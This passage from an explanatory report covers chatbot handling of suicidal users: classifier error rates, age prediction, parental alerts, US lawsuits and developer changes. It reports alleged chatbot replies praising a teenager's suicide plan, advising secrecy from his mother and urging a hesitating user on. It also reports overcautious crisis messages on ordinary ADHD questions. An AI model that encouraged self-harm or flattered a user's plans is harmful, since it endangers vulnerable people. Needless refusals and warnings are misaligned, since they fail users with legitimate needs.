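OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. It has to detect these conversations to count them, so detection errors also distort the count. No newer rate from the company is known, but ChatGPT's audience has grown. According to Constantin, OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. At the same rate, that would mean 1.5 million people a week.

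The table below uses the older total of 800 million users, of whom 1.2 million would show such signs. The error rates are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own.

| Invented classifier | Right flags | Wrong flags | People missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else | 1.08 million | 8 million | 120,000 | 12% |
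| Catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.08 million | 800,000 | 120,000 | 57% |
| Catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 600,000 | 80,000 | 600,000 | 88% |

The first classifier's false flags would outnumber its correct ones by more than seven to one, because so many people are not at risk. It would still be very good by most standards, since it classifies 99 per cent of those people correctly. A developer can make the flags more trustworthy by raising the threshold, as in the last row, but would then miss half of the people at risk.

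OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

False alarms also build up. If a classifier wrongly flagged a random 1 per cent of ordinary users each week, it would wrongly flag about 41 per cent of them at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and nurses.

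Human reviewers could remove many wrong flags, but only if they had time to read them. At five minutes a case, the 9 million weekly flags in the first row would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's trusted-contact scheme, which covers only adults who have signed up, uses a "small team of specially trained people", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. To extend the same review to every user who mentions suicide, OpenAI would have to hire far more reviewers or raise its threshold a great deal.

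### Predicting an attempt

Finding talk of suicide is much easier than predicting whether someone will act. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over that time.

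Newer statistical models do better at ranking people by risk, but still can't pick out the few who will die. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most were good at separating higher-risk from lower-risk people, but for most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than about 1 in 100 people identified as high-risk later died by suicide.

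An AI company has data most of those researchers lacked, including months of a person's messages and the times they were sent. That data might allow better predictions, though no AI company is known to have published a test of this. It can't help identify people who never mention their suicidal thoughts.

A weak prediction can still be useful if the response to it is gentle. The United States Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to identify the 0.1 per cent of its patients at highest estimated risk of suicide, and asks clinicians to review these patients' care and contact them. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues evaluated the programme in 2021 and found fewer recorded suicide attempts among these patients, but no difference in deaths by suicide. The error rate a chatbot developer can accept also depends on what the chatbot does when it flags someone.

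### What each mistake costs

With the first classifier in the table, acting on every flag makes sense only if the good from one correct response outweighs the harm from about seven mistaken ones. The families would say it easily does, because a life may be at stake. But most of the people flagged correctly would not have died that week, so a correct response usually does much less good than saving a life.

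| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the classifier misses someone |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | The user is annoyed and may ignore the next one | The user doesn't see a number they might have called |
| Stricter model | The user loses some legitimate answers | The ordinary model may give a dangerous reply |
| Notice to parents | A child loses privacy, and some children face punishment | The parents don't find out that their child needs them |
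| Call to police | Officers arrive at the home of someone who was safe | Nobody reaches a person in immediate danger |

A needless helpline message does little harm, so developers can show it often, but teenagers who keep seeing it under ordinary questions may stop reading it before they need it. Constantin describes tests in which Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT's teenage version 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Common Sense Media's clinical experts thought none of the questions called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27.

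Passing a conversation to a stricter model is also a fairly mild precaution, since the company tells nobody and can switch back when the subject changes. A historian might lose a useful answer, but a user whose earlier messages suggest danger would get a more careful reply. The threshold for switching models could therefore reasonably be low.

Police visits are at the other extreme. Even with the better classifier in the second row, automatic calls to the police would send officers to about 800,000 people a week who had shown no sign of suicidal intent. Some would be frightened or taken to hospital against their will, and others might never confide in a chatbot again. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) limits possible police involvement to "rare cases of acute distress" among under-18s.

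Failing to recognize that an adult is in danger can be just as harmful. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT, had told her parents in autumn 2024 that she was anxious and sleeping badly. According to NPR, they attributed this to her job search. Her conversations with ChatGPT contained much clearer evidence than her parents had, so in a case like hers, detecting the danger is less difficult than deciding what a company may do about it.

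### When OpenAI alerts parents

A notice to parents lies between these extremes, so its threshold is harder to choose. OpenAI has offered such alerts since it launched parental controls in September 2025. Common Sense Media tested in 2026 what would trigger one. Constantin describes how testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

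Four alerts arrived during several weeks of broader testing. Two came before OpenAI introduced its teenage version in August, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Two more came after the launch, both within an hour of testing on the relevant subject.

OpenAI disputes the result for the new accounts. It says alerts may take hours to become active after a parent and child link their accounts, and a spokesperson said most of the tests may have finished before then (The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. It has not said how many, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI's objection weakens the result.

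Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. Its evidence fits that explanation, but the accounts that produced alerts had also sent hundreds of messages, so the classifier had many more chances to flag one. Testers could tell the two explanations apart by linking new accounts, waiting a full day and then sending one explicit message from each.

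If OpenAI waits for a pattern, it will send fewer false alarms, but it may miss a child who discloses suicidal thoughts only once. A clear statement of intent is stronger evidence than a long run of ambiguous remarks, so a sensible alert system would let either trigger a review.

### Guessing a user's age

Rules for teenagers also depend on a classifier that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began using one widely in January 2026, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). According to Constantin, it bases its estimate on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave.

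The only known error rate for OpenAI's system is high. The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote in March 2026 that the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12 per cent of cases. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so the same rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

OpenAI is not known to have published how often it mistakes adults for minors. If it did so with 5 per cent of 700 million adults, it would restrict 35 million of them. About 72 per cent of the people it classed as minors would still be under 18, because minors are far more common among users than people with suicidal intent are.

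Adults can correct the mistake by proving their age, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who resent having to. An outside company, Persona, may ask them for an official document or a selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that account's age, so a child who borrowed a parent's verified account would probably get the adult version indefinitely.

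Common Sense Media also had testers sign up as 19-year-olds but write like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 messages about subjects such as puberty, school lockers and needing a parent's permission. Constantin says that none of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may be too short for a system that looks at long-term habits. Still, OpenAI had promised to apply the under-18 rules whenever it was unsure, and two conflicting ages ought to count as a reason for doubt. Instead, the system deferred to the age entered at sign-up.

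In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (September 2025), Vaishnavi J asked how accurate age prediction must be when a mistake treats a 13-year-old as an adult. The required accuracy depends partly on the rules for adults, and it rises as a developer relaxes them. If ChatGPT reliably refused to help any user with a suicide plan and encouraged all users to confide in someone, a misclassified child would lose parental alerts and some stricter rules but keep the most important protection.

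### When a parent is part of the danger

A classifier can correctly flag a user's distress and still lead to the wrong response. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, an invented 14-year-old lived with an abusive father after her mother's death. She wrote about wanting to die and said her father would become violent if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI sent no alert in that test. Alerting her father could have put a real child in her position in more danger.

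Her messages contained enough information for a reviewer to choose a different response. The reviewer could look for another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, or contact child protection services if the danger was immediate. OpenAI could also let teenagers name a second trusted adult when they link their account to a parent's. Some would choose badly, and an abusive parent might find out whom they had named, but the company would have someone to alert other than the parent the child feared.

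Reviewers can't always rely on a teenager's account of a parent. Adam Raine believed that his mother had seen his injury and ignored it, but he may have been mistaken. A child's claim that a parent would be angry is a weak reason not to tell that parent, because many loving parents would be upset. A specific account of violence is a much stronger reason. When reviewers can't decide, they could contact someone trained in child protection before the parent. This would take some time, but reviewers wouldn't have to assume that it's safe either to tell the parent or to stay silent.

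### How crisis lines decide to send help

Human crisis lines face the same choice and usually begin by asking more questions. Counsellors on the American 988 line ask about callers' suicidal intent, their ability to act on it and their connections to other people, then try to agree with them on a way to stay safe. The line's policy is to send emergency services without the caller's consent only when the danger seems imminent and the caller can't or won't accept anything less intrusive.

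Crisis counsellors usually don't have to send emergency services without the caller's cooperation, even when they think the caller is at imminent risk. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 such calls to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the predecessor of 988. Counsellors won the caller's cooperation in about 76 per cent of the calls and sent emergency services without it in about 25 per cent. The counsellors reported these results themselves, so the figures may make the service look better than it was. Trans Lifeline, a helpline run by and for transgender people, promises not to call emergency services without consent, partly because its callers may fear the police.

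A follow-up question works like a second test. Suppose the first classifier in the table flags 9 million people, and ChatGPT asks each of them whether they are thinking of acting on suicidal thoughts. If their answers confirm 80 per cent of those at risk and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the others, about 864,000 correct flags and 400,000 wrong ones remain. The share of correct flags rises from 12 to 68 per cent. However, the two tests together now miss 28 per cent of the people at risk, because some will deny it.

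Research on asking about suicide suggests that the question also does little harm to someone flagged by mistake. It is therefore worrying that ChatGPT's teenage version seems to ask less than its predecessor did. Constantin reports that nearly all replies to serious mental health prompts contained a question before the August 2026 launch, and only 13 per cent did afterwards.

### The figures OpenAI could publish

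OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its classifier's error rates. To measure them, it could ask clinicians to read a sample of conversations without seeing the classifier's scores. The sample would have to include conversations the classifier had not flagged, to find users it missed. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15 showing suicidal intent, by the company's estimate, so the clinicians would need to read a larger share of the conversations with middling or high scores. Statisticians could then adjust for the uneven sampling.

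Clinicians will sometimes disagree about a user's risk. When OpenAI asked experts whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging replies rather than risk, but risk is unlikely to be much easier to judge from a transcript. Published error rates should show how much the results vary with who did the labelling, and whether the classifier performs worse for teenagers or in languages other than English.

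Figures on what happens after an alert would be even more useful. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, gave the average time they spend on ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express. The company could also report how many alerts it sends, how quickly they arrive, and what parents and teenagers say about them a month later. It should survey the teenagers separately and in private, since a parent who reacted violently would be unlikely to report it.

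Withholding alerts from some families to create a comparison group would be hard to defend. But OpenAI could randomly assign families to receive either a warning alone or a warning with advice on how to start the conversation, and compare how many teenagers in each group got help.

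## Does the law hold the company or the user responsible?

Detecting that a user is in danger doesn't by itself make a company legally responsible for what happens next. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages, but they have to show that the law required the company to act and that his own decision did not end its responsibility. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the free act of the person who died, so they have rarely held anyone else liable. No court is known to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot developer should be an exception.

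The most detailed ruling so far is the *Order* (2025) in *Garcia*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway let Megan Garcia pursue all her claims except intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge dismissed that claim partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Garcia's son, Sewell, and Garcia wasn't present.

Conway ruled on the allegations alone. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she couldn't consider evidence from Google about any corrective measures it took after its staff raised concerns. She also applied Florida law, so her reasoning may persuade the California judges in the ChatGPT cases but doesn't bind them.

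### Whether a chatbot is a product

OpenAI argues that strict product liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, can't apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), whether it applies is a central question in the coordinated California cases, which numbered 33 by December 2026. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

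Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. Conway cited a federal appeals court that refused to treat them that way when a plaintiff blamed video games, films and internet content for killings. But she also cited a Florida court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, because the injured person claimed the app's design had distracted a driver.

She drew the same distinction for Character.AI, treating the app as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about the app's design, including the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms. She had also complained about its content, citing sexual messages and the replies on suicide.

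Legal commentators disagree about whether this ruling settled that the chatbot is a product. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that it "constitutes a product under Florida law", while Mondaq says the question remained open. Conway decided it, but only for claims about design. She didn't find that the design was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers wrote of harms that all the defendants "had a legal duty to prevent". This slightly overstates the ruling, because Conway held only that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty.

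The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Lyft, because a chatbot's design produces its words. Sycophancy, for example, comes from training, but users encounter it only in the wording of replies. Conway listed human mannerisms such as stuttering among the design complaints, so she might have treated habitual agreement the same way. She also wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that could make almost any harmful reply grounds for a design claim.

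Judges in California have disagreed about whether product liability law applies to social media platforms. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims but let a negligence claim over the platforms' features continue. A few weeks later, a federal judge decided that some features could count as products.

Plaintiffs can also win without relying on product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had refused to extend product liability to them. The trial court reportedly upheld the verdict in June, again separating the platforms' design from the content on them. Design is harder to separate from content in OpenAI's case because its own model writes the replies,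 whereas users write most of the posts on Meta's platforms.

A product liability claim would challenge OpenAI's default deference to users more directly. Under one California test for a design defect, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would have to justify continuing conversations about suicide when it could have used a hard stop. In a negligence case, the families would have to prove that this choice was unreasonable.

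### Whether the company had to protect the user

Negligence requires a duty of care. A hospital owes one to a suicidal patient because it can supervise and restrain them. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control of an app as equivalent to custody.

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted a different argument, based on the Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it. She held that, on the facts alleged, the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. The order doesn't specify which precautions would have been enough, so it favours neither a hard stop nor a crisis referral.

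California law also distinguishes between creating a danger and failing to rescue someone from it. Its best-known case on counsellors, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), helps OpenAI against claims that it failed to rescue a user. The parents of a 24-year-old man who died by suicide argued that the pastors who counselled him should have referred him to licensed professionals. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no such duty, even if they could foresee the danger. It feared that liability would discourage people from offering counselling. Miers and Yeh make a similar argument about chatbots.

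The families can answer that the pastors gave religious counselling, which the state had chosen not to license, whereas OpenAI sells a mass-market product. They also accuse ChatGPT of much more than failing to refer someone for help. If it praised Adam's plan and advised him against confiding in his mother, it made his situation more dangerous, and *Nally* gives OpenAI much less protection for that.

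OpenAI has also told a court that it shouldn't have to meet the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. It was responding to lawsuits over a February 2026 attack that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

The plaintiffs in those 41 suits allege that two OpenAI employees reviewed the attacker's account, saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). OpenAI says the account did not meet the company's threshold for notifying the police and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI couldn't make the same argument about Adam, who allegedly told ChatGPT directly that he intended to act.

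A company's duty to warn depends partly on which dangers it knew about. Judge Richard Seeborg made this point when he let the Soelberg estate's federal suit continue, in a ruling that didn't address fault. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he said the risks known to OpenAI might differ for self-harm and for harm to others. Proof that the company ignored warnings about violence wouldn't automatically show that it ignored warnings about suicide.

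### Whether suicide breaks the chain of causation

Even a careless company is liable only if its carelessness helped to cause the death. In California, the plaintiff has to show that it was a substantial factor, though not necessarily the only one. In *Raine*, OpenAI denies that it was, pointing to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. A defendant can also argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, meaning a later, independent act that frees earlier wrongdoers from liability.

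A California appeals court held in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that people who intentionally cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. A widow had brought the case, alleging that the defendants deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband before he died by suicide.

The court set a stricter rule for carelessness. The defendant may be liable if the person couldn't control the impulse, but not if they understood what they were doing and could have stopped. This is close to Feinberg's question of whether a choice is voluntary enough to be someone's own, and in court the answer can decide whether a family receives compensation.

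Adam allegedly discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months, and OpenAI could cite his planning as evidence of control. His parents could reply that a person can plan carefully while too ill to resist, and that on 27 March he wanted someone to find out and stop him. Michael Lines may have an easier argument than Zane Shamblin's family, since he says he was manic when ChatGPT encouraged him. Adam's being 16 wouldn't settle the matter, because the test depends on state of mind rather than age.

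*Tate*'s rule for intentional wrongs doesn't require proof of an uncontrollable impulse, which gives the Raines another reason to allege intentional misconduct. But the defendants in that case allegedly wanted to cause distress. The Raines say OpenAI knowingly accepted a danger to keep users engaged, which isn't the same as wanting Adam to suffer.

Another exception applies when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone can't avoid liability by arguing that the patient's act was deliberate, because suicide was the danger it had to guard against. The families could make the same argument against OpenAI, but it would work only if the court first accepted that the company had such a duty.

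In Florida, a person who never reads a product's warnings usually can't blame a missing one. The defendants objected that Garcia hadn't described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's technology. Conway found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway did not rule on the broader question of whether Sewell's suicide broke the chain of causation.

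### Whether breaking the terms of use matters

In its response in *Raine*, OpenAI attributes Adam's death at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Thubron, the company says he broke terms that prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

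Misuse is a strong defence when a manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected it, but a manufacturer normally has to design for the misuse it can foresee. OpenAI will find it hard to show that it couldn't have expected this misuse. Its May 2024 Model Spec already included guidance on responding to people with suicidal thoughts, so the company clearly foresaw that users would bring up suicide, even if it can fairly say that it never intended ChatGPT to help with a suicide plan.

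OpenAI also cites a term telling users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or factual information. That term might matter if someone had relied on a false statement about a medicine. But Adam's parents object mainly to ChatGPT's help and encouragement, which would have been dangerous even if all its facts were correct.

A child's agreement to such terms is also weaker than an adult's, since minors can usually cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled Sewell's on his behalf, and Conway let her seek the return of what the companies had gained from his subscription fees and data. Conway didn't decide whether breaking an app's terms could defeat a claim over a death.

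A jury might still find the user partly at fault. California juries can divide fault by percentage, so if a jury set damages at $1 million and assigned 30 per cent of the fault to the user, the family would normally receive $700,000. The reduction could be larger for an adult who ignored repeated advice to get help than for a 16-year-old, whose conduct a jury would compare with that of a reasonable person of the same age. Jurors would also have to consider whether the user was too ill to follow the advice.

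### California's law against aiding suicide

Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to die by suicide. The Raines cite it in their claim that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful. The Shamblin family relies on it too, along with the law on involuntary manslaughter.

These are civil cases, but the plaintiffs want to use criminal law to show that OpenAI did wrong, partly through negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can count as carelessness. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, four of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' coordination motion include such claims. Conway allowed one in *Garcia*, but it concerned a Florida law on the sexual exploitation of children and provides little guidance on suicide.

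The main difficulty is the word "deliberately" in section 401. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide sued over Ozzy Osbourne's music. The California appeal court held that section 401 requires active and intentional participation in a suicide, and that recording a song for the public did not meet that standard. ChatGPT, by contrast, allegedly discussed one identified person's suicide plans with them for months. But OpenAI can say that none of its staff intended any user to die, and a language model has no intention that criminal law recognises.

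The families could argue that continuing to offer the product after so many warnings was deliberate enough. That would stretch the meaning of "deliberate" considerably, because knowing that a product will harm some users isn't the same as intending to encourage a particular person's suicide. California now bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Even if that law applies to these cases, the plaintiffs would still have to prove the company's own state of mind.

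Massachusetts courts have convicted a person for words alone. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a judge found Michelle Carter guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the suicide of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. She was 17 and he was 18 when he died. When Roy became afraid and stopped during the attempt, Carter told him to continue and did nothing to get him help.

The judge based the conviction on her instruction rather than her many earlier messages encouraging Roy. He found that Roy had broken the chain of causation by stopping, and that the instruction made her responsible for what followed. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. In an earlier ruling in the case, it had distinguished her conduct from offering support to a mature adult with a terminal illness who has decided to die.

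| Alleged conduct by a chatbot | *Nally* | *Carter* | Section 401(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't refer the user to help | A counsellor who isn't a therapist has no duty to refer | Someone who created the danger may have to get help | Probably not aiding |
| It answers questions about methods | Doesn't settle this | Not the basis of the conviction | Could be aiding, if deliberate |
| It urges a hesitating user to continue | Doesn't settle this | Can be manslaughter if reckless and a cause of the death | Could be encouraging, if deliberate |

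The allegation closest to *Carter* is Garcia's claim that the character told Sewell his doubts were no reason to stop. Shamblin's exchange about his brother's graduation and Adam's exchange on 27 March are less direct parallels, because neither family alleges that ChatGPT's messages in that exchange told the user to act.

Carter also knew exactly what was happening to Roy. In a chatbot case, the court would have to determine what the company's staff knew and whether they ignored it. *Carter* would give the families a clear rule against urging on someone who hesitates, but it wouldn't require every chatbot to end a conversation or alert a parent.

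### Whether the replies are protected speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's whole case. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

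Judge Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is protected speech, though Mealey's reported that she had ruled it isn't. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The companies settled before she returned to the issue.

Conway reasoned that speech must express something, and she doubted that a language model's words did. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out a company's decision to exclude a message with an AI system that makes the decision itself.

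OpenAI could argue that its Model Spec expresses the company's own choices about what ChatGPT should write. That argument works well when ChatGPT refuses a request, but badly for its alleged praise of Adam's plan, which broke the Model Spec's rules and would be hard to present as OpenAI's message. The company would do better to rely on users' right to receive replies, whoever or whatever wrote them.

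Courts have sometimes held people liable for speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station ran a contest in which teenagers raced to find a disc jockey, and one of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. But in *McCollum*, the appeals court found that the First Amendment protected the music and noted that the singer hadn't urged listeners to act in real time. A chatbot's private, immediate replies look more like the broadcast than the music, though a court would still have to decide whether they encouraged the user to act.

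The wording of section 401(a) could also weaken the families' case. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide because it covered too much protected speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it. If California's courts took the same approach, claims under section 401(a) based on encouragement would be at risk, but the families could still rely on evidence of practical help.

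OpenAI has a stronger speech argument when ChatGPT provides plain facts. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company's position in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. In a suicide case, OpenAI could say the same about facts anyone can find in a library, but it couldn't describe praise for a plan or advice to hide an injury as neutral information.

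### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why Facebook usually isn't liable for what its users post. The families can argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT's replies, because OpenAI's model generated them. A developer could answer that the model learned from other people's text and was responding to the user's prompts, but a columnist also draws on other people's writing and is still the author of the column.

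Character.AI has a better argument when users create the characters or edit the replies. If Sewell rewrote a sexual message, the company could say that he provided it. But Garcia alleged that even characters created by users depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway didn't rule on Section 230.

A company that relies on both Section 230 and its own freedom of speech also has to explain how a chatbot's reply can be both the company's expression and information provided by someone else. Developers can avoid this problem by relying on users' right to receive speech instead of their own right to speak, which is another reason for them to prefer that argument.

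### The rulings to watch

Judge Ethan Schulman, who is handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases, could give the first broad answer under California law. As of early December 2026, no ruling on whether those complaints state valid claims was publicly known. If he treats ChatGPT as a service, the families' negligence claims and *Nally* will become more important. If he follows Conway, the parties will probably argue over whether sycophancy and the lack of a hard stop count as design or content.

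The Florida State University cases could test Conway's distinction in her own state. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the federal court in November to dismiss the revised claims. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the judge may decide whether a therapist's duty to warn can apply to a chatbot company, unless she first grants OpenAI's request to move the dispute to British Columbia. Both sets of cases concern violence against other people, so neither court would have to decide whether a user's suicide ends the company's responsibility.

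A jury would probably have to decide who is responsible in each case separately, using the complete chats and medical evidence. A verdict for Adam's parents wouldn't guarantee one for Zane Shamblin's, even if both used the same version of ChatGPT.

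## What developers changed, and whether it worked

Chatbot companies began changing their products long before any court could decide who was responsible for a user's death. Most of the changes make the company or its chatbot defer less to the user on specific points. Companies and outside groups have tested how the chatbots now reply, but no known study has measured whether fewer people come to harm. The lawsuits' accounts are still allegations, and a change that would have prevented an alleged reply doesn't prove that the chatbot gave that reply.

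### The changes since Garcia sued

| Date | Change | What the company defers to less |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces a helpline pop-up for users who mention self-harm | The user's account of the chat as fiction |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | The user's wish to keep talking |
| Late August 2025 | Meta says it is training its chatbots not to discuss suicide with teenagers | A teenager's choice of subject |
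| September 2025 | OpenAI tests a router that sends sensitive messages to another model | The user's choice of model |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls and alerts | A teenager's wish for secrecy, if a parent has linked the account |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates its default model with clinicians' advice | The user's beliefs and judgment when in distress |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | A minor's wish for a companion chatbot |
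| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 | A teenager's request for help in hiding harm |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the wide use of age prediction | The age the user gave |
| January 2026 | Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters | A minor's wish for a companion chatbot |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The user's choice of an unusually agreeable model |
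| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI introduces trusted contacts | An adult's wish for secrecy, with earlier consent |
| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI announces safety notes that carry over between chats | The user's latest message, read on its own |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | A teenager's wish to treat the chatbot as a friend |

Character.AI made the largest change. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November, and until then would limit them to two hours a day, lowering the limit in stages. It replaced the chats with Stories, in which a teenager picks the characters and genre and then chooses where the plot goes. This format gives teenagers much less opportunity to confide in a character. The app allegedly failed to detect when Sewell Setzer was writing about himself. Ending open-ended chat removed that problem for minors, but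 adults can still chat freely, so the rule depends on telling minors from adults.

When Meta, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it was suspending its AI characters, it let teenagers keep using its general assistant. Google already let parents use its Family Link controls to block its Gemini chatbot for children under 13.

OpenAI's parental controls require the teenager's cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the teenager has to accept a parent's invitation and can later unlink the accounts, though the parent is then notified. Linked parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. When software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that this would cause some false alarms and preferred them to staying silent.

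Alerts can reach only parents who have linked an account. OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 update that it had seen "encouraging engagement from families", but gave no number. Common Sense Media is more pessimistic. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, it argues, mainly from experience with social media, that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls.

The router applies to adults too. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before replying. The company said its tests showed that these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By late September, OpenAI was testing the system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch was temporary and applied to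 one message at a time.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI update its default model. According to OpenAI, they wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October.

### How OpenAI measured the October update

OpenAI used three measures. It estimated how often replies in real conversations fell short of its standards, and used software to score replies to more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on each subject. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model's replies with those of earlier models. OpenAI gives these results:

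| Subject | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Test replies that met the standard, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

The clinicians found less improvement than the software's scores showed. On emotional reliance, the scores imply that failures fell by 94 per cent, from 50 in every 100 replies to 3, while the clinicians found a drop of 42 per cent. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the software was used to compare it with an earlier GPT-5. OpenAI had already claimed that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so the clinicians might have been expected to find the larger drop.

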